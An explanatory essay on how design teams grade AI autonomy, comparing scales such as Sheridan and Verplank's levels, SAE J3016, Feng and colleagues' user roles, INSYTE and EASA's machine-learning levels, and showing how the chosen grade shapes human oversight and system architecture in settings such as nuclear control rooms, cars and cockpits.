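# Levels of AI autonomy in system design: how a team's grading of human control shapes risk and architecture

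## What an autonomy level is and why design teams assign one

An autonomy level is a grade on an ordered scale of how far a system decides and acts without a person. Engineers have drawn up such scales for aircraft, factories and power systems over the past fifty years, according to *Navigating the AI Autonomy Continuum*, a US Department of Defense guide for software teams. Many organisations now grade AI systems in the same way. A design team often chooses the level before the system exists, because the level determines what the people around the system will have to do, and much of the safety engineering depends on those duties.

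Suppose a power company plans an AI tool for a nuclear plant's control room. The model reads the plant's instruments and occasionally outputs a change, such as a small reduction in reactor power. The company first describes the tool as an adviser. Each change appears on a screen, and an operator checks it against other instruments before making or ignoring it. Later the company describes the tool as a controller, and its output goes straight to the equipment that moves the control rods while the operator watches.

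The same model can pose different design problems depending on whether it advises a reactor's operator or controls the reactor directly. An operator can reject a wrong recommendation, so the designers of an adviser worry about what the screen shows and whether an operator who has seen a thousand good recommendations will check the next one. A controller's wrong output immediately changes the reactor, so its designers need hard limits on what the model can command, a way to detect a bad command before its effects spread, and something that can take over.

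The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) give a similar example in their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), and point out that no standard deals specifically with such a tool. The industry is working on both versions. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon offered US plants an assistant that helps staff navigate masses of documents, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). A month later, engineers at Purdue University took a step towards the controller by adjusting a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a US first, according to Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (2026). Microsoft and the US Department of Energy are using AI to automate reactor control, according to Larson's *Microsoft’s $60 Million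 Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (2026).

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a Google AI that recommended cooling settings to data centre operators from 2016. The operators carried out the recommendations by hand but found that this took too much effort. By 2018, the AI controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sent its chosen actions to the building. Google added eight safety mechanisms. For example, the local control system checked every instruction against its own limits, and a breach of the safety constraints triggered an automatic switch to a neutral state. Google also confined the AI to a narrower operating range and accepted smaller energy savings as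 a result.

Gamble and Gao do not say which mechanisms the advisory system already had and which Google added, so we cannot tell from this case how much of the design came from the change of role. Still, a switch to a neutral state would be pointless in a system that only gives advice.

### Automation and autonomy

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish automation from autonomy by how a machine arrives at its response. Automation acts on a specific task according to rules that engineers wrote beforehand. A reactor protection system acts without a person, but it is automation because it starts up when a measurement passes a set limit. The regulators define autonomy as a set of capabilities that lets a system respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before it went into service.

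Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of a conventional system and readily spot one that is malfunctioning. Many AI systems are harder to check because they give users little information about how an output follows from the inputs. In 2024 the regulators knew of no method for quantifying the probability that an AI component would fail.

Scales of autonomy mostly measure how little a person is involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an AI agent (software that takes actions in some environment) to operate without its user. By that measure, a reactor protection system would score near the top because it acts without waiting for a person, although the regulators class it as automation. A design team needs to know how involved a person is, which determines who can catch an error, and whether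 the system follows fixed rules, which determines whether anyone could have listed the likely errors in advance. Two systems with the same autonomy level can therefore differ greatly in how predictable they are.

### Capability and agency

A team can set a system's autonomy well below its capability, which is what the system is able to do whether or not anyone permits it. A high autonomy level is therefore not a mark of technical quality. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for oil and gas engineers at ExxonMobil, who have about 20,000 unstructured field reports to review each year. The assistant can plan, query databases and call other software well enough to complete tasks under supervision. ExxonMobil allows it only to advise, because nobody can reverse a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well, and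 the engineers have no independent record to check the assistant's answers against.

A weak system can also have high autonomy, since it can work unsupervised on a simple, well-defined job. Researchers disagree somewhat about how far autonomy can be separated from capability. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Zheng and colleagues set a maximum autonomy level for each capability level, though they accept that a less capable system may get more freedom than a stronger one if its scope is tight enough.

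Agency is what a system can perceive and affect through its tools, data and actuators. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that the same model may have read-only access to a database in one deployment and permission to write to it in another, so its agency changes even though the model does not. A system can have little agency and a lot of autonomy. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user has more agency and less autonomy.

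In these terms, the power company raised the model's agency by connecting it to the control rods, and raised its autonomy by removing the operator's approval. The company could have made the connection and kept the approval, so that the rods moved only after the operator pressed a button. Safin and Balta argue that designers should set agency and autonomy together. The more autonomy a system has, the less chance people have to correct its errors, and the more its designers should restrict its agency to what the model can handle reliably alone.

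### Grades have an order but no distances

Autonomy levels are usually numbered, but the numbers are not suited to arithmetic because the scales are ordinal. The levels have an order but no fixed distance between them, just as finishing places in a race do not show how far ahead the winner was.

ExxonMobil's levels of permitted autonomy illustrate how the steps between levels can differ. At level 1 the system performs a small task when a person calls it, and that person corrects any mistake. At level 2 it makes recommendations and people carry out every action. The step from 1 to 2 widens the system's influence on decisions, but its output still affects the outside world only through a person. At level 3 the system acts under supervision, with safeguards such as approval or the ability to undo a step. At level 4 people set the goals and limits beforehand and no longer oversee individual steps,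 some of which may be irreversible. The step from 3 to 4 therefore removes human oversight of individual steps, which the step from 1 to 2 leaves in place, so there is no reason to think the two add the same risk or require the same amount of engineering.

The boundaries between levels are also partly a matter of convenience. Zheng and colleagues accept that another organisation might merge the two lowest levels of their capability scale. A system at capability level 4 would then be at level 3, with no change to its software.

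Averaging autonomy levels is unsafe for the same reason. Suppose one plant runs two tools at level 3, and another runs one tool at level 2 and one at level 4. Both plants average 3. If a team relabels level 4 as 10 and level 5 as 11, the new labels keep the order and so hold the same information as the old ones, but the averages become 3 and 6. Comparing the averages therefore reveals nothing about the plants, because the result depends on the choice of labels.

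The average also wouldn't help a designer, because the second plant has no tool at level 3, and its tools at levels 2 and 4 need different safeguards. DoD guidance therefore advises software teams to choose a level for each workflow separately. A team might keep AI under direct human control for cryptographic code but let a group of coordinated agents release new software.

### In, on and out of the loop

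Many designers describe human involvement with three phrases instead of numbers. A person is *in the loop* if the system must wait for their decision before it acts. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. People are *out of the loop* if the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. The control-room adviser keeps its operator in the loop, while the controller puts the operator on the loop.

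The term "in the loop" works as a first description, but it leaves out most of what an engineer has to build. It covers at least two mechanisms that Safin and Balta keep apart. A checkpoint is a fixed pause at which a person must approve before the system continues. An escalation is a conditional pause, in which the system hands a case to a person because it is uncertain or the case is out of scope. A checkpoint can catch a confident mistake if the reviewer examines the work properly. Escalation saves the reviewer's attention for difficult cases, but the system will not pause when it is wrong and confident. To build a checkpoint, the team needs to know in advance which step deserves review. Escalation requires a measure of confidence that tracks the system's real errors, which is much harder to get.

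Feng and colleagues divide the user's involvement more finely, into the roles of operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The phrase "in the loop" could describe both a collaborator, who can take over the agent's work at any time, and a consultant, who may have no way to take control and can only send comments and requests. In their scheme the user can also be another AI agent, so an "approver" need not be human.

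"On the loop" is even vaguer, since it doesn't specify how much time the person has or what they can see. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies write in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that when AI directly influences industrial equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe a slower danger. An operator who comes to trust a system that usually works may stop monitoring it, and is then no longer an effective backup despite still being classed as "on the loop."

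A designer needs to know how much human control a system allows, meaning a person's practical ability to notice a problem and stop, correct or override the system in time to prevent harm. A stop button contributes to human control only if someone has a reason to press it and enough time to do so.

Someone or something must still run a reactor after its AI controller stops. This fallback takes over when a system fails or encounters conditions its designers didn't plan for. It can be a person at manual controls or an older, simpler machine. In Google's data centres, for example, conventional rules resumed control of the cooling whenever operators switched the AI off. CISA recommends that every AI-enabled industrial process have a way to return to traditional automation or manual operation.

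### From grade to architecture

The argument for grading a system early is that the grade influences what the team assumes about human control, that assumption affects the risk, and the risk affects the architecture. Architecture here means the system's parts, their boundaries and their connections, including monitors, backups and points of human approval.

In the control room, grading the AI as an adviser assumes that an operator will check each recommendation and reject the bad ones. If so, few of the model's errors reach the reactor, and the team can use just a screen and a read-only feed of plant data. Grading the AI as a controller assumes that an operator may notice an error late or miss it. Safety then depends more on other ways to stop a bad command, which the team has to build. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC discuss one option, a conventional system that limits the AI's inputs and outputs.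 If every output within those limits is safe, the plant's owner can rely more on the wider architecture and less on the model.

The autonomy level may even affect the design of the building. Existing guidance for nuclear control rooms covers clean air, sufficient oxygen and low radiation, because people have to work there during an accident. If AI systems reached full autonomy, that guidance could shift towards protecting equipment, according to the trade journal NEI Magazine. A company that chooses the level after construction will already have paid for a control room designed for people, whether or not it needs one.

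This is why the regulators consider it good practice to describe an AI system's intended use thoroughly, including which functions go to the AI and whether people can intervene, so that later analyses and design decisions can draw on that description. The DoD guide likewise warns that choosing the wrong level of autonomy for a workflow can create security gaps and put the mission at risk. Both recommendations come from experienced bodies, but neither source compares projects that graded early with projects that did not. Early grading can also fail in practice, because operators may have less time to act than the grade requires, or a team may design the system it always intended to build and fill in the grade afterwards.

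## What the main scales measure

A team that wants to grade a system early must first choose a scale, and the same number can mean different things on different scales. On the usual scale for cars, a level 3 car needs a person inside who is ready to take over the driving. On one maritime scale, a level 3 ship has nobody on board in that role, according to *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a single way to classify AI systems in any industry.

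Porter and colleagues date the first scale of this kind to factories in the 1950s, and list later ones for ships, farms, mines, railways and hospitals. Nearly all grade how independently a system works from its operator, but they define independence differently. Some look at who chooses and carries out each action, while others look at who takes over after a failure or what role the user has.

### Who chooses and who acts

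Many commercial divers were dying in the North Sea in the 1970s, and engineers wanted machines to do more of the seabed work. Computers could not yet run an underwater robot unaided, so Sheridan and Verplank, at MIT, studied arrangements in which an operator on the surface gave a computer a short job and watched it work. Their laboratory had a robot arm that could unscrew a nut by itself once the operator had placed the arm on the nut. The operator could take back control immediately by pulling the control stick.

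*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) grades the division of control between human and computer on ten levels. The table paraphrases a shorter version of the scale from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
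| 1 | Nothing | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts after a set delay | Can veto during the delay |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
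| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and selects what to report | May or may not find out |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person | Nothing |

On this scale, the nuclear control room adviser is at level 4. It shows one recommended change, which the operator can make or ignore. If the company connects the model to the control rods but keeps an approval button, the tool is at level 5. The controller is at level 7 if the screen always shows what it has done.

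From level 2 to level 4, the person has fewer and fewer options to consider. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the person does nothing. At level 5 the rods stay still until the operator approves, but at level 6 they move unless the operator objects, even if the operator has left the room. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out.

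The scale does not account for time, so a level 6 system gets the same grade whether it allows two seconds or a whole day for a veto.

Parasuraman and colleagues extended the scale because it covers only choosing and acting, while machines also do work that comes before a choice. They split a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The control-room adviser collects and interprets the plant's readings with almost no human help, recommends a single change, and leaves the operator to make it. Turning the adviser into a controller raises the grades for deciding and acting but not for acquiring and analysing information.

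Separate grades can reveal a risk that a single grade for decisions would miss. Suppose the adviser also selects which readings appear on the operator's screen. Its grade for decisions is still 4, and the operator can still refuse any recommendation. But if the adviser leaves out the one reading that shows a fault, the operator sees no reason to refuse.

The model is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can add the work of coordinating with the machine. They therefore recommend judging each choice mainly by its effects on people, such as workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

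Human-factors researchers doubt that the model predicts behaviour well. Replying to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that observations often fail to match the predictions. The four functions are still useful as a list of what to grade. SESAR, a European air traffic programme, gave each function its own numbered levels. The European aviation regulator EASA and some clinical researchers also grade AI by how it divides work and decisions with people.

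### Who takes over when the system fails

When a driving system fails on a motorway, someone or something has to bring the car under control within seconds. SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, accounts for this need in its levels of driving automation, which engineers often call J3016, after their document number. SAE published the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2026), in September 2026.

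The levels depend on what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, the work a driver does from second to second, such as steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events. It doesn't include choosing where to go. The levels also depend on the operational domain, the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for, such as motorways in dry weather.

The names in the table below come from the 2021 edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions*.

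| Level | Name (2021) | Who performs the driving task | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver, with help on steering or speed | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Driver, who supervises while the system steers and controls speed | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System, within its operational domain | A person, after an alert or an obvious malfunction |
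| 4 | High driving automation | System, within its operational domain | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System, wherever a human could drive | System |

A level 2 system may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the person is still the driver and has to watch the road. At level 3, the person can do something else until the car alerts them. According to ISO and SAE International's joint *Taxonomy and definitions* (2021), the car may still act to limit the harm if nobody responds, such as by stopping in its lane. At level 4, safety no longer depends on a person responding.

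The 2026 edition replaces the old names with short descriptions that make these duties clearer. At level 3, for example, the car drives itself in the conditions it was designed for, and a person has to take over only after an alert or an obvious vehicle fault. SAE warns that these descriptions are not the full definitions.

SAE gives a level to the feature in use, so the same car can be at level 2 on a motorway and level 0 in a town. The level describes the role the design assigns to a person, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is running still has the role of driver. A designer can therefore use an SAE level to identify who is supposed to catch an error, but not as evidence that they will.

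Automatic emergency braking has no SAE level because it intervenes only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role. It would be at about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it brakes without asking the driver.

SAE also says that its levels are "nominal rather than ordinal," as Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a study of how people use the scale. A nominal scale names categories without ranking them. The levels are ordered in one respect, because each step passes some of the driver's work to the system. But a level 4 shuttle that can only circle a car park is not a better product than a level 2 system that works on every motorway.

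In practice, people treat the levels as a ranking. Some manufacturers advertise "L2+" systems to suggest that they are close to level 3, though the driver must still pay attention. A member of the J3016 team rejected such labels in a 2021 interview with SAE's magazine, *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering*, because a system either performs the whole driving task or needs an attentive driver.

Experts disagree about how to grade even simple features. Kim and colleagues count lane-keeping assistance as level 1, while SAE gives it no level because it intervenes only briefly. The disagreement may come from the name, which can mean either a system that keeps the car centred or one that nudges it back when it drifts.

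### What role the user plays

Feng and colleagues wrote their scale for software agents, which often work in settings where a pause does little harm. If an agent stops halfway through writing a report, for example, the report can be finished later. Their five levels therefore deal less with emergencies than with how the user and the agent divide the work.

One example is meant to show that autonomy is a design choice. The model, its tools and the user's request stay the same, and only the level of autonomy changes. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release.

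- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans the research and calls on the agent for small jobs, such as summarising a report. The agent acts only when the user asks it to or approves its suggestion.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. They divide the tasks and work in parallel, with a shared record of progress. The user can change the agent's work or take it over at any time.
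- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which topics to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to edit its work directly.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it cannot continue, for example because it needs a password, or when it needs approval for an important action. The user can specify beforehand which actions require approval.
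- **Level 5, observer.** The agent completes the report alone. The user can read its activity logs and has an emergency off switch, but no other control.

Whether the user is a consultant or an approver can depend on how the agent phrases a question. A level 3 agent might ask the user what a report should look like, while a level 4 agent selects a format and asks the user to confirm it. The user makes the final choice in both cases, but an approver can agree without thinking about the alternatives. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at level 4, along with recognising which actions are important enough to need approval.

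Each of Feng and colleagues' roles covers an agent's whole pattern of work, while Sheridan and Verplank's levels fit a single decision better. For example, an agent at Feng and colleagues' level 4 waits for approval before important actions, which is Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, and takes all other actions without asking, which is their level 7 or higher.

### One car on three scales

Suppose a manufacturer builds a system for slow motorway traffic. The car steers, brakes and watches the road, and a display shows each manoeuvre. The driver may read a book but must take over within ten seconds of an alert. The driver can take the wheel at any time.

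The car is at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it brakes without asking and then shows what it did. It is at SAE level 3 because a person is the fallback. It doesn't fit clearly into one level on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the driver can take control at any time, like a collaborator at level 2, but gets alerts only when the car has a problem, like an approver at level 4.

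The manufacturer could keep the same software but tell drivers to watch the road constantly. It could instead remove the steering wheel, leave the passenger only a stop button, and design the car to park itself safely whenever it cannot continue.

| Version of the system | Sheridan and Verplank | SAE | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver must watch the road | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Driver may read but must answer an alert | 7 | 3 | 2 or 4 |
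| Passenger has only a stop button | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale gives all three versions the same grade because in each the software chooses when to brake and does so without waiting. A team that used only this scale could miss that the versions pose very different engineering problems. If the driver must watch the road, the manufacturer needs a way to tell whether the driver is watching. If the driver may read, the alert has to come early enough for the driver to take over. If the passenger has only a stop button, the car has to reach a safe place by itself even after a part fails.

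The SAE scale also misses some differences in control. One system might suggest a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it, while another changes lanes by itself. SAE puts both at level 2 because the driver supervises either way. Sheridan and Verplank's scale puts the first lane change at level 5 and the second at level 7. The difference matters because the second driver has to notice and correct a bad lane change after it has begun.

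### The case against a single number

Some critics think engineers should stop using autonomy levels. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended this in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) after reviewing the department's studies of levels and finding them of little help to designers. A level suggests that a vehicle works the same way for a whole mission, but the division of work between people and machines changes from one function and phase to the next. A drone might fly to an area by itself but need a person for every decision once it arrives. The board also thought that levels drew attention to the machine, when success depends on how well people and machines work together.

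*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) makes the related argument that people use "autonomy" for both self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. ExxonMobil's assistant for oil and gas engineers is more self-sufficient than self-directed, since it can complete tasks under supervision but has permission only to advise. A single number can't show this gap, or the opposite one, where a machine is hazardous because it has more freedom than ability.

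Porter and colleagues add that a low grade can make a system look safer than it is. The grade describes the operator's duty but not what makes that duty hard. A team might treat a system as low-risk because it is "just" level 1 or 2, but the operator may struggle to keep it safe if it learned its behaviour from data and works in surroundings that change quickly.

Vague wording is another complaint. During the UK parliamentary debates that led to the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act, a government minister said that the SAE levels "lack the precision needed for technical standards," as Porter and colleagues report. Kim and colleagues think the SAE scale is confusing because it combines what the system can do, where it can do it and what the person must do in one number.

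Kim and colleagues also cite a survey, taken before any level 3 car was on sale in Europe, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. The levels may not have caused this confusion. Another survey they cite found the word "pilot" in the names of four out of ten commercial level 2 systems, and those names probably misled more people than a technical document did. The owner's manuals that Kim and colleagues examined, for systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, do not use the levels.

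### Several numbers instead of one

One remedy is to grade several properties separately. In 2005, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), which has three dimensions: mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from a human operator. A robot that crosses an empty warehouse alone is as independent as one that crosses a battlefield alone, but their ALFUS grades for environment would be very different. Safin and Balta's pairing of autonomy with agency is a simpler scheme of the same type.

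INSYTE, a framework by Porter and colleagues, has eight dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. It draws on 25 projects in fields such as healthcare, shipping, mining and aviation.

| Dimension | Level 0 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Engineers wrote all the rules | Engineers mostly set high-level goals |
| Adaptiveness | Works only without uncertainty or change | Copes with many foreseen and some unforeseen changes |
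| Breadth | Does one type of task | Does many types of task |
| Depth | Takes one routine step | Takes many very complex steps |
| Environmental diversity | Nothing else is present | Unlimited kinds of things and interactions |
| Environmental dynamism | Little or no change | Changes are at least two of frequent, fast and large |
| Independence from intervention | Needs continuous human action | Needs no human action |
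| Independence from oversight | Needs continuous monitoring | People review it only after an accident or incident |

Underspecification captures the distinction nuclear regulators draw between automation and autonomy. A conventional reactor protection system is at level 0, while an equally independent learned controller would be at a much higher level.

INSYTE also grades intervention and oversight separately, because a system that rarely needs correction may still need constant monitoring, perhaps by law. In the motorway example, the system is at level 0 for oversight if the driver must watch the road, and at about level 2 if the driver need only respond to an alert. At level 2, people check the system in exceptional cases, usually because it prompts them. The traffic and most of the software are the same in both cases, so most of the other grades barely change and a designer can see which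 human duty has changed.

None of INSYTE's dimensions directly covers who takes over after a failure. A team using INSYTE for a car would need to record that separately, whereas SAE's one-digit levels include it.

Porter and colleagues plot the eight grades on a radar chart, which has a spoke for each dimension and a line joining the grades. The chart makes it easy to compare two versions of a system, but the area inside the line can mislead. The grades are ordinal, so a system with twice the area doesn't have twice the autonomy. Reordering the spokes also changes the area. Comparing the systems one spoke at a time is safer.

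More dimensions also require more judgements. To grade breadth, for example, a team has to decide whether two tasks are different types or variants of the same type. Porter and colleagues tried to reduce this uncertainty with an online worksheet that includes examples and asks users to record their reasons. Seven people tested the framework, and nine more tested it after the researchers had clarified the wording. The tests were meant to show whether people could use the framework and found it useful. They did not compare the safety of systems designed with and without it.

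Kim and colleagues suggest using fewer dimensions. Experts would grade a driving system's capabilities and operational domain separately from the human's responsibilities, while the public would see a few plainly named modes, such as "assisted driving" and "unsupervised automation." Their proposal draws on a workshop with seven European experts, so other regulators and manufacturers may want something different. They also concede that it will be hard to produce a scheme that is clearly better than SAE's.

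### Why rules and contracts still use one grade

INSYTE grades a system from six options on each of eight dimensions, which allows 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, combinations. This helps an engineer describe a system precisely, but nobody can write a rule for each combination. A law that requires extra safeguards for "highly autonomous" systems has to define which systems qualify. Lawmakers who start from eight grades must decide which ones matter and how to combine them, and may end up with a single category anyway.

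SAE designed its levels partly for this purpose. According to the 2018 edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions*, the levels should clarify the driver's role, help lawmakers and standards bodies define what their rules cover, provide a framework for technical specifications, and save time as a shorthand. Some US states have written the levels into legislation. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the scale's tenth anniversary, describes how J3016 first gave engineers a shared technical language and later put more emphasis on human roles.

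Feng and colleagues propose a similar use for their own levels. An independent body would test an AI agent and issue an autonomy certificate stating the highest level at which the agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Other developers could then predict how the agent would behave alongside theirs. For example, a group of only level 1 agents would be of little use because they would all wait for instructions. The developer would need to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool.

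A single threshold can still separate cases that are almost equally dangerous. Feng and colleagues imagine a safety test of whether an agent can earn money by itself. A level 5 agent succeeds, while a level 4 agent fails because it stops for approval. If a user can approve with one click, the two agents pose similar risks, yet a rule that applied only to level 5 would not cover the level 4 agent.

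Carmakers and policymakers often deal with this by starting with the level and turning to the details later. Participants in Kim and colleagues' workshop said that carmakers use levels in early meetings to set rough goals for a new model, then switch to specific features during development. Policymakers likewise use the levels to explain the technology, then write rules about particular features and requirements. SAE leaves room for this approach by describing J3016 as a taxonomy and not a safety standard. In *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, compared the document to a constitution because it sets out the basics and other SAE groups write more detailed definitions that agree with it.

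A contract can combine the two in the same way. A buyer might ask for a level 3 system under the 2026 edition of J3016, then specify the roads, speeds and weather it must handle, how many seconds the driver has to respond to an alert, and what the car must do if the driver doesn't respond.

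## How a team assigns a grade during design

A team has to work out which level of a scale its system belongs to. EASA, the European aviation regulator, gives a detailed procedure for this in its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). The paper is not binding, but it previews rules that EASA expects to write, and companies can use it in the meantime to prepare an AI system for approval.

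### From a list of users to a level

Suppose a company is developing a cockpit tool that listens to air traffic control and suggests the next radio frequency. The company first lists the people who will use the tool, with their roles, responsibilities and expected training. It then lists the goals and tasks each person will have when using it. EASA wants these tasks described at the level where the person interacts with the system. "Switch to the next frequency" qualifies, while "turn speech into text" is too detailed because the pilot plays no part in it.

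The company also has to decide where the system ends. In aircraft design, a system is a group of related parts that performs a function. In air traffic management, a system also includes procedures and people, so the same software could belong to a much larger system.

The next step is the concept of operations, which describes how people will use the tool and who does what. It covers the operational domain, the risks the company already knows about, and scenarios in which the tool works badly, such as when it misrecognizes a spoken number on a noisy channel. EASA expects the company to involve pilots in the planning and design, and to record how it used their input.

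Engineers also use the concept of operations to decide what data to collect for the model. If the company forgets to write that pilots will fly in regions with unfamiliar accents, nobody will look for recordings of those accents, and the tool may fail there.

Engineers also break the system's functions into smaller ones and assign each to a component, which determines which components use machine learning. The company can then choose a level from EASA's table, paraphrased here, and must justify the choice.

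| Level | EASA's name | What the AI does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Helps the user to make a decision | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, and a user can override it after an alert | Limited |
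| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The user has full authority at the three lowest levels, so a team has to tell them apart by the work the AI does. EASA divides that work into Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions. A tool that sorts incoming messages for the pilot is at 1A. The radio tool is at 1B because it helps the pilot choose a frequency. An AI that decides at a set height whether to land or climb away is at 2A because it makes and carries out a decision that the pilot can overrule.

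Above 2A, the levels differ in how much authority the user keeps. The designers of a 2A system fix the division of tasks in advance, while at 2B the pilot and the AI can redivide the work during the flight. EASA describes a descent in which the AI manages the speed, so the pilot leaves the throttles alone and manages the aircraft's attitude and trim. At 3A, a person might oversee a fleet of drones and end one drone's flight after an alarm, whereas a 3B system operates with nobody there to intervene.

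### Rules for difficult cases

Suppose the radio tool also tunes the radio once the pilot accepts its suggestion. EASA's text supports grading it as either level 1 or 2A. One note allows automatic actions at level 1 as long as the AI makes no decisions, but the description of 2A includes an AI that carries out the user's decision. EASA says to assume the higher level in doubtful cases, so the cautious grade is 2A.

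When a system's functions fall at different levels, EASA gives the whole system the highest level. An assistant that displays the weather, recommends routes and automatically configures the aircraft for landing would be at level 2A, even if pilots mostly use it for the weather.

This rule would give absurd results if a team applied it to every small function. For example, the radio tool filters noise from the audio with no pilot watching, which looks like 3B on its own. Almost any machine learning system would reach the top level if graded this way. EASA therefore tells teams to grade the high-level tasks they listed at the start, and to leave out tasks that people or conventional software perform alone.

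The level also stays the same throughout a flight. A virtual co-pilot that only gives advice during the cruise but shares the flying during the approach is classed as 2B the whole time. A car's SAE level, by contrast, can change during a journey. EASA keeps the level fixed because it uses the level, together with how critical the system is, to decide how much evidence the developer must provide. The developer needs to know how much evidence is required before building anything, and can't build the same software to one standard for the cruise and another for the approach.

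These rules still leave a team some freedom to pick a flattering description. The same software could be described as "help the pilot find the frequency", which suggests level 1B, or "manage the radio", which suggests level 2. A reviewer therefore needs to see the task list and the concept of operations as well as the level.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes HaGen, a tool that uses reports of past aviation incidents to suggest combinations of hazards to a safety analyst. The team that built it grades it 1A because an expert reviews every output and the model makes no decisions. Those reasons rule out level 2 but not 1B, where a person also makes every decision. The stronger argument for 1A is that HaGen widens the range of hazards an analyst considers. If analysts began using it to choose which hazards to put in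 a safety case, 1B would fit better.

HaGen's grade also depends on the analysts actually reviewing its output. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) similarly says that an AI tool aviation organisations use in their work may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without that check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk.

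### What EASA has changed since Issue 02

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. Issue 02 gave detailed guidance only for levels 1 and 2. The proposal extends that guidance to level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from stored knowledge).

EASA's scheme now also has a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user and without any link to a decision. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Issue 03, gives the example of a system that processes sensor data in the background. The post separates levels 0 and 1 only by whether a user interacts directly with the AI, while EASA's own summary also requires that a Level 0 system have no link to a decision. That second condition could matter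 because a background system that discards a sensor reading a pilot needed has influenced the pilot's decision without interacting with the pilot.

For level 3, mefby reports two new forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only after the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, an independent machine monitors the system in place of a person.

EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that a second proposal will connect these specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, also reports that the agency is moving towards domain-specific requirements. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it will classify AI systems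 by their level of authority and treat the effect on safety as an additional criterion, which keeps the basic idea of Issue 02.

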